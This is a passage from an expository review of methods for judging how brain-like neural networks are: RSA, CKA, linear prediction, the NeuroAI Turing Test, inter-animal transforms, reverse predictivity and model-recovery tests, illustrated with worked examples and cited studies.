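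A scores higher on linear prediction because it contains everything needed to predict the voxels, but B scores higher on the other two measures because it has the brain's dominant property in roughly the right proportion. RSA on squared distances gives almost the same values as CKA here, though RSA with ranks or correlation distances can differ.

The same sensitivity to strong components appears in real recordings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared RSA with debiased CKA across brain regions. The two measures correlated at 0.91, but CKA gave relatively larger values in a higher visual area and smaller ones in early visual cortex, where finer and weaker components matter more.

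CKA may also hide differences between training runs. *Visual perception of liquids* (2020) trained one architecture 100 times and found CKA values just below 1 in the first layer, but two networks can differ in many weak components and still score that high.

### Does the order survive in practice?

Höfling and colleagues cite *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) found this inconsistency when comparing recurrent networks with electrode recordings from monkeys.

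Different measures sometimes agree. Höfling and colleagues scored 47 vision models on fMRI from ten people watching short videos, and the V-JEPA 2 family of video models came first under both linear prediction and RSA. Gokce and colleagues found that their scaling trends kept the same direction under RSA and CKA, but the trends were weaker unless the researchers first fitted a linear mapping. They evaluated the layers they had chosen for linear prediction, which may have put the unfitted measures at a disadvantage.

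Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, provide rank correlations, though for a different kind of comparison. They ranked 27 representations of speech by how well each reproduced the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages, with no brain data:

| Measures compared | All 27 | Without untrained and image models |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
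| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first column comes largely from networks that every measure ranks low. The measures agree less on the order of the 16 serious candidates, which is the order researchers most need to know. Including many untrained networks in a benchmark could therefore make its ranking look more robust than it is.

Changing the stimuli can reorder models just as much. For English, Khaous and Wisniewski kept RSA fixed and compared rankings of 16 candidate models across different random sets of vowels. The rankings correlated at 0.84 when each set had 14 vowels, but only 0.31 when each had five. When two measures rank models differently on a small set of stimuli, the researcher should first check whether either ranking is stable across stimulus sets.

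The choice of measure can reverse a general conclusion. In Gokce and colleagues' study, networks that were better at recognising objects also had higher brain scores. The correlation was 0.83 for macaque IT, and 0.67 across all eight datasets for ImageNet networks with at least 40% accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) used V4 and IT recordings from the same macaque experiment but found a correlation of −0.70 across 43 public ImageNet networks.

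Qian and colleagues' measure first finds the direction in each system's activity that best separates two categories, such as cars and boats. It then correlates the positions of individual images along those directions and ignores everything else. A network could predict most of the neural activity and still differ from the brain in which cars are hard to tell from boats. But they always used each network's second-to-last layer, which may suit some networks better than others. They also found that networks from the same family were much more alike than networks from different families, so their 43 networks are not independent cases.

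*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that RSA and measures that match individual units separate different kinds of vision model, and different brain regions, more reliably than linear prediction does. This is a reason to use them alongside linear prediction, not to replace it, because they measure different things. Williams points out that a network may predict the brain well even if the brain predicts the network badly. RSA and CKA give the same score in both directions. If model A leads on linear prediction and model B leads on RSA, and both leads hold up under resampling, then A contains more of the information in the recordings, while B organises its information more as the brain does.

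## Does predicting a brain as well as another brain does make a model brain-like?

The top-ranked model in a comparison may still be a poor model of the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose an absolute standard. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's behaviour could pass for a person's. In their version, a model passes if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from each other. A model of a whole person or animal has to pass on both behaviour and brain activity, but researchers can test a model of one brain region on activity alone.

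### From a noise correction to a standard of success

The researcher first chooses a measure of difference $M$, which could come from linear prediction or RSA, and collects two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

$X_i$ is the recording from subject $i$, and $X_m$ is the model's activations for the same stimuli. $\Delta_{\text{brains}}$ contains the distances between subjects, and $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ contains the model's distance from each subject. The model passes if the two sets do not differ significantly in a statistical test and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

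When cross-subject prediction is used as a noise ceiling, it is supposed to show how well a perfect model could do, so it is too low if people's signals differ. The NeuroAI Turing Test makes those differences part of the standard. Take the earlier voxel with a true ceiling of 0.50, and suppose other people's brains predict it at 0.40. A model that scores 0.42 passes, although it still misses some of the reproducible response. Feather and colleagues want papers to report the similarity between brains as well as correcting for noise, because the two numbers measure different things.

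The comparison also has to allow for noise in the predictor, because another person's recording is noisy and a network's activations usually are not. If two people have identical signals and the voxel's reliability is 0.25 in each, their responses correlate at only 0.25, so a model with a raw score of 0.30 seems to beat a human brain. Feather and colleagues therefore divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities on both sides. The other person then scores $0.25/\sqrt{0.25\times0.25} = 1$, while the model scores only $0.30/\sqrt{0.25} = 0.60$. Estimating these reliabilities takes repeated measurements, which many story and film datasets lack.

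A model can also pass because the study is too small to detect a difference. With two monkeys, there are two distances between brains (one in each direction) and two between the model and a brain. A rank-sum test on two values against two cannot give a p-value below 0.33, so no model could differ significantly. Requiring that the model's distances not be systematically larger helps, but two animals are too few to judge this reliably. A safer test would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to fall within that limit.

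Feather and colleagues collected figures in which models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals in some common datasets from macaque IT and mouse visual cortex. Models are far below the consistency between animals in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and clearly below the similarity between people in fMRI recordings of hearing. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers need new benchmarks more than small improvements on the nearly saturated ones.

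The standard can be too easy when the recordings contain few neurons or stimuli, because the brains then predict each other badly. Feather and colleagues accept this, but see it as a limitation of the data. They advise measuring how the similarity between brains grows with more neurons, stimuli and repetitions. If the similarity is still rising when all the data are used, a model that passes may fail on a larger dataset.

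### The strictest mapping that links real brains

Whether a model passes also depends on the mapping, since a flexible mapping can make very different systems look alike. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose choosing the mapping by how well it predicts one real subject's responses from another's. They define the Inter-Animal Transform Class (IATC) as the smallest set of functions that does this as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if the other contains all of its functions and more. For example, matching each neuron to exactly one other neuron is stricter than linear regression, because every such matching is also a linear mapping.

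In principle, a researcher would search through all possible sets of functions. Thobani and colleagues instead compared a handful of known methods in three steps:

1. Map the responses of one subject to those of another for the same brain area, and measure the accuracy on new stimuli.
2. Map between different areas too, and check that the method still tells them apart.
3. Take the method that does best on both, and use it between the model and the brain in both directions.

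For the second step, they used the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to other areas. Suppose a good mapping gives $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, so $s = 0.5$. If a stricter mapping fails to match even the same area across subjects, the values might be 0.8 and 0.9, which lowers $s$ to 0.11. A very flexible mapping might give 0.2 and 0.3, so $s = 0.33$. A mapping can therefore identify areas poorly because it is too strict or because it is too flexible.

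Thobani and colleagues first used copies of AlexNet, trained from different random seeds, as simulated subjects. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well because of the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input to get its output. Before this step, the copies were almost linearly related.

In a simplified example, one copy has units that receive inputs $a$ and $b$, and a unit in the other copy receives $a-b$. A weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ predicts that input exactly. But if every unit then outputs zero for a negative input and leaves other inputs unchanged, a weighted sum of the first copy's outputs no longer predicts the second copy's output exactly. When $a=-1$ and $b=-3$, the first copy outputs 0 and 0, while the unit in the second copy outputs 2.

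The simulated networks used a smoother function, softplus, which never quite reaches zero and so can be inverted. The researchers inverted it, fitted a linear mapping, and applied softplus again. They call this the Zippering Transform, because the copies diverge after each activation function and converge again at the next layer's inputs. It predicted the other copy much better than linear regression did and separated the layers better. A flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns was not much more accurate than the transform.

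They then tested the methods on data from real subjects. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the Zippering Transform was more accurate than linear regression. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons even when the two populations differ in size, was the least accurate. In human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression was the most accurate. The Zippering Transform was close but no better, perhaps because each voxel averages over many neurons.

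So for human fMRI, the best candidate for the IATC is the regression that most researchers already use, but they also have to run it from the brain to the model.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Topographic networks are trained with a penalty that makes neighbouring units respond alike. In earlier work, matching individual units distinguished them from non-topographic networks, but ordinary regression from model to brain did not. Thobani and colleagues found that regression from brain to model separated the two clearly. It favoured networks with an intermediate penalty, which had also best reproduced the spatial layout of visual cortex. Using both directions also separated convolutional networks from transformers more strongly than soft matching did.

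The reverse mapping, which predicts a model's features from brain responses, can expose features that the model has but the brain lacks. Suppose a network contains every feature in IT plus a thousand others. The forward mapping can give the extra features weights near zero, so they hardly affect the brain score. The reverse mapping has to predict every feature, and it fails on the extra ones because brain responses carry no information about them.

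*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found this asymmetry in macaque IT. Networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. Two monkeys' neurons predicted each other about equally well. The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object on varied backgrounds and 300 more in styles such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's announcement of its publication, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The units that matched IT also predicted behaviour better, which is some evidence that the mismatch matters for more than the score.

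A low reverse score is harder to interpret than a low forward one. Researchers record from a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT, so a model unit that seems to have no counterpart may correspond to neurons they missed. The symmetry between monkeys suggests that missed neurons don't fully explain the low score, but the targets in that comparison are also a small sample of neurons. Researchers could check by taking two trained copies of one network and predicting all the units of one from a few hundred units of the other. If many units still looked unpredictable, the same result with a brain would be weak evidence of a mismatch.

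A network can also raise its reverse score by becoming simpler. A network with only one feature would get a perfect reverse score if IT shared that feature. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks with a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance fell from one principal component to the next (*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*). When the variance fell more steeply, 168 IT sites explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%, and the network's effective dimensionality dropped.

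They combined the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ as $2FR/(F+R)$, which rose from about 20% to 31%. Solving for $F$ implies that the forward score fell from about 60% of the variance to about 33%. Rounding makes the first figure imprecise, but the loss looks larger than the "modest" one they describe. The experiment shows that training can reduce the asymmetry, but not that the simpler network works more like IT. The same concern applies to topographic networks, since making neighbouring units respond alike may also make them easier to predict.

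### Equal scores, different patterns across regions

Höfling and colleagues applied the NeuroAI Turing Test to the 47 vision models and ten people in their video study. They also called a model *effectively equivalent* to the best one in a region if its average score there fell within the 95% confidence interval for the best model's average. They computed each region's interval by resampling the ten people.

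Most regions had several equivalent models. The best-scoring models included V-JEPA 2, which learned from videos; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and VGGT, which learned to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

Höfling and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic. It uses the uncertainty of one model's score, which is often much larger than the uncertainty of the difference between two models' scores, so some of the models it groups together may differ reliably.

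On the same recordings, the best models reached or passed the similarity between pairs of people in almost every region when measured with linear prediction, but not with RSA. The largest version of V-JEPA 2 had the highest RSA score overall. It reached 86% of the similarity between people in one region of the dorsal stream, which processes motion and location, but only 30% in part of the fusiform gyrus, which helps to recognise faces and objects.

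The success with linear prediction may be partly due to noise in each person's recording, which lowers the level a model has to reach. Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person's recording from the average of the other nine, which reduces this noise. The resulting reference level was substantially higher, and they suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

They then added a test that uses 19 visual regions at once. They took one region in one person, such as V1, and measured its similarity to each of the 19 regions in another person. These 19 numbers are the region's *alignment pattern*. They computed the same pattern for the model layer that best matched V1 and correlated the two patterns. A good model of V1 should resemble each of the other regions as much as V1 does.

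Here is an invented example with three regions:

| | V1 | V4 | Fusiform area | Correlation with human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The two models match V1 equally well, but B matches every other region about as well as it matches V1. B is therefore a good general predictor but a poor model of V1 in particular.

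In the real data, the patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. For six regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections in brain scans of 1,065 other people. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA models reproduced them badly despite their high scores, and requiring a good pattern as well as a good score ruled these models out for most regions.

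The correlation ignores the overall size of the numbers, so it can hide a large difference. A model with similarities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45 in the example would have a pattern correlation of 0.90, even though it hardly distinguishes between the regions. Reporting the patterns themselves avoids this problem.

Höfling and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish between models that are useful for predicting brain activity and models that work like the brain. A high score may be enough to show that a model is useful, but not that it works like the brain.

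### Which dimensions of the response does a model recover?

Two models can also have the same score in one region but predict different parts of its activity. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) look for these differences in the directions along which the predictions vary. With two voxels, for example, the responses can rise and fall together, or one can rise as the other falls. A model whose predictions always move both voxels together captures only the first direction.

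They first found which directions are reproducible in one person. They split the repeated responses to each image into two halves, predicted each half from the other, and kept the directions along which the predictions varied. After many random splits, they gave each direction $j$ a weight $\omega_j$ for how consistently it appeared.

Next, they predicted the same person's responses from a network or another person's brain. For each reproducible direction, they calculated $c_j$, which is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along it and 0 if they cannot vary along it at all. The coverage of the $k$ most reproducible directions is the weighted average

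$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_j}$$

and the recovery profile is the list of these values as $k$ increases. Suppose three directions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network that recovers 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 of them has a coverage of 0.95, and one that recovers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 has a coverage of 0.71.

Nakamura and colleagues analyzed how visual areas from V1 to V4 responded to 515 images in the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Three directions carried 88.6% of the weight on average. When they predicted one person's responses from another's, coverage was 0.96 for the most reproducible direction and 0.87 for the top ten.

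They then looked for pairs of predictors whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. When both predictors were human brains, average coverage differed by less than 0.035 in 90% of pairs. They also found 29 pairs of a trained and an untrained network with the same architecture, all of which would have been ties on an ordinary brain score. In 23 of these pairs, average coverage differed by more than 0.035, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

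This is good evidence that similar scores can hide the effects of training. The separation remained when the researchers limited every prediction to the same two or three directions, so it did not depend on trained networks using more directions.

But coverage gives a network credit for a direction if its predictions vary along it, even if they are often wrong there. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say that high coverage supports a claim about one region, one dataset and one kind of mapping, and does not make a whole network brain-like. They also tested only early and intermediate visual areas, where people may differ less than in higher areas.

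### Checking the method on networks

Nobody knows the right model of the brain, so researchers cannot use brain recordings to check how often the best-scoring model is the right one. A model-recovery test replaces the brain with a known network. The researcher treats that network's responses as recordings, scores several candidate models against them, and checks whether the right candidate scores highest.

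Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with six vision architectures. The target was usually a copy of one candidate trained from a different random seed. They removed most of the difficulties of a real experiment by using noiseless responses, always including the right architecture among the candidates, and "recording" 3,000 units per layer.

With linear regression, the right architecture scored highest for most layers. But for some layers of ResNet18, which processes an image in a single pass, CORnet-S scored highest, and it has recurrent connections that send activity through the same units repeatedly. A neuroscientist with that result might have wrongly concluded that the system was recurrent. With CKA, which fits no weights, the right architecture always scored highest, though sometimes by a narrow margin.

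They then removed the exact match and tested whether the measures could still identify the general type of network, comparing 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two types' scores overlapped widely, and for many layers the difference between them was not significant on either measure. A high score for an architecture is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses the same type of computation.

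Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicted macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If the correct model scores no higher than this, a better model may have little room to improve on AlexNet's score. The Zippering Transform suggests one reason two copies of AlexNet don't predict each other better. They are nearly linearly related before the activation function but not after it, so linear regression understates how alike they are. A mapping that accounts for the activation function might give the correct model a clearer lead.

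The right network was also easier to identify with photographs and synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind, so the smaller number may explain part of the difference.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, made the test more realistic by including noise. They used human judgments instead of brain recordings. In each trial of the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, a person saw three photographs and chose the one least like the other two. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these choices, and adjusted the randomness of each network's answers to match the disagreement between people.

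Avitan and Golan then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices. They refitted all 20 networks from scratch, including the one that had produced the data, and tested them on new images. With a few thousand trials, the network that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, while guessing would identify it 5% of the time. With 100,000 trials, which they describe as typical of small-scale experiments, it ranked first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it ranked first less than 80% of the time.

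Reducing every network to 500 principal components did not help, so the problem did not come from some networks having more features. The errors also favoured particular networks. A version of CLIP often scored best on data that other networks had generated, and networks that had needed a large transformation to match human choices often scored below another network on their own data. This is probably because each network's transformation had to be fitted again from limited data. CLIP started closer to human judgments, so it needed a smaller transformation.

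Avitan and Golan warn that these percentages do not carry over to brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements per stimulus instead of one choice. The percentages also depend on the set of candidate networks. With 30 networks instead of 20, the success rate levelled off at about 70%. Real experiments pose a further difficulty because, unlike in the simulations, the true model is almost certainly not among the candidates.

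### If people differ, how much flexibility is fair?

Stricter mappings, or none at all, might reduce these failures but could also make the networks look like poor models of people. When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, they identified the right network more often, but the networks predicted real human choices much worse.

Defenders of flexible mappings reply that human brains would also fail a strict test when compared with each other. Thobani and colleagues point out that one person's neocortex can have up to twice as many neurons as another's, so the neurons in two brains cannot all be matched one to one. Soft matching allows for different numbers of neurons, but it was still poor at linking the same area across mice or across people. If a mapping fails to show that one person's V1 is similar to another's, we can learn little about a model from its low score under that mapping.

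A flexible mapping can still hide a real mismatch between a network and the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) examined network units that respond selectively to categories such as faces. These units lacked the stable response profiles of the human regions that specialise in the same categories. They were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those regions, because a linear mapping can build the regions' responses from other features. Good prediction therefore does not show that the network has anything like a face area.

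The IATC is a reasonable way to choose how flexible a mapping should be, since it allows a model only the adjustments that real brains need. Thobani and colleagues go further and say that predicting accurately does not really conflict with identifying the right mechanism. Avitan and Golan found a sharp conflict, but they set a different task. Thobani and colleagues checked whether a mapping could tell brain areas or network layers apart, while Avitan and Golan checked whether it could tell apart 20 networks that had all been fitted to the same human choices. A mapping may be strict enough to separate V1 from V4 and still too flexible to separate two good models of V4.

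A model-recovery test of the IATC would help settle this. Researchers could train several copies of each architecture to stand in for different subjects, add realistic noise, and record only a small sample of units. They would then find the strictest mapping that links the copies, apply it in both directions to every candidate, and count how often the correct architecture scores highest. Different random seeds are a poor substitute for the differences between people, as Thobani and colleagues acknowledge, so success would not guarantee that the method works on brains. But if the method failed even on these networks, passing the same test with a real brain would be weak evidence for any particular architecture.
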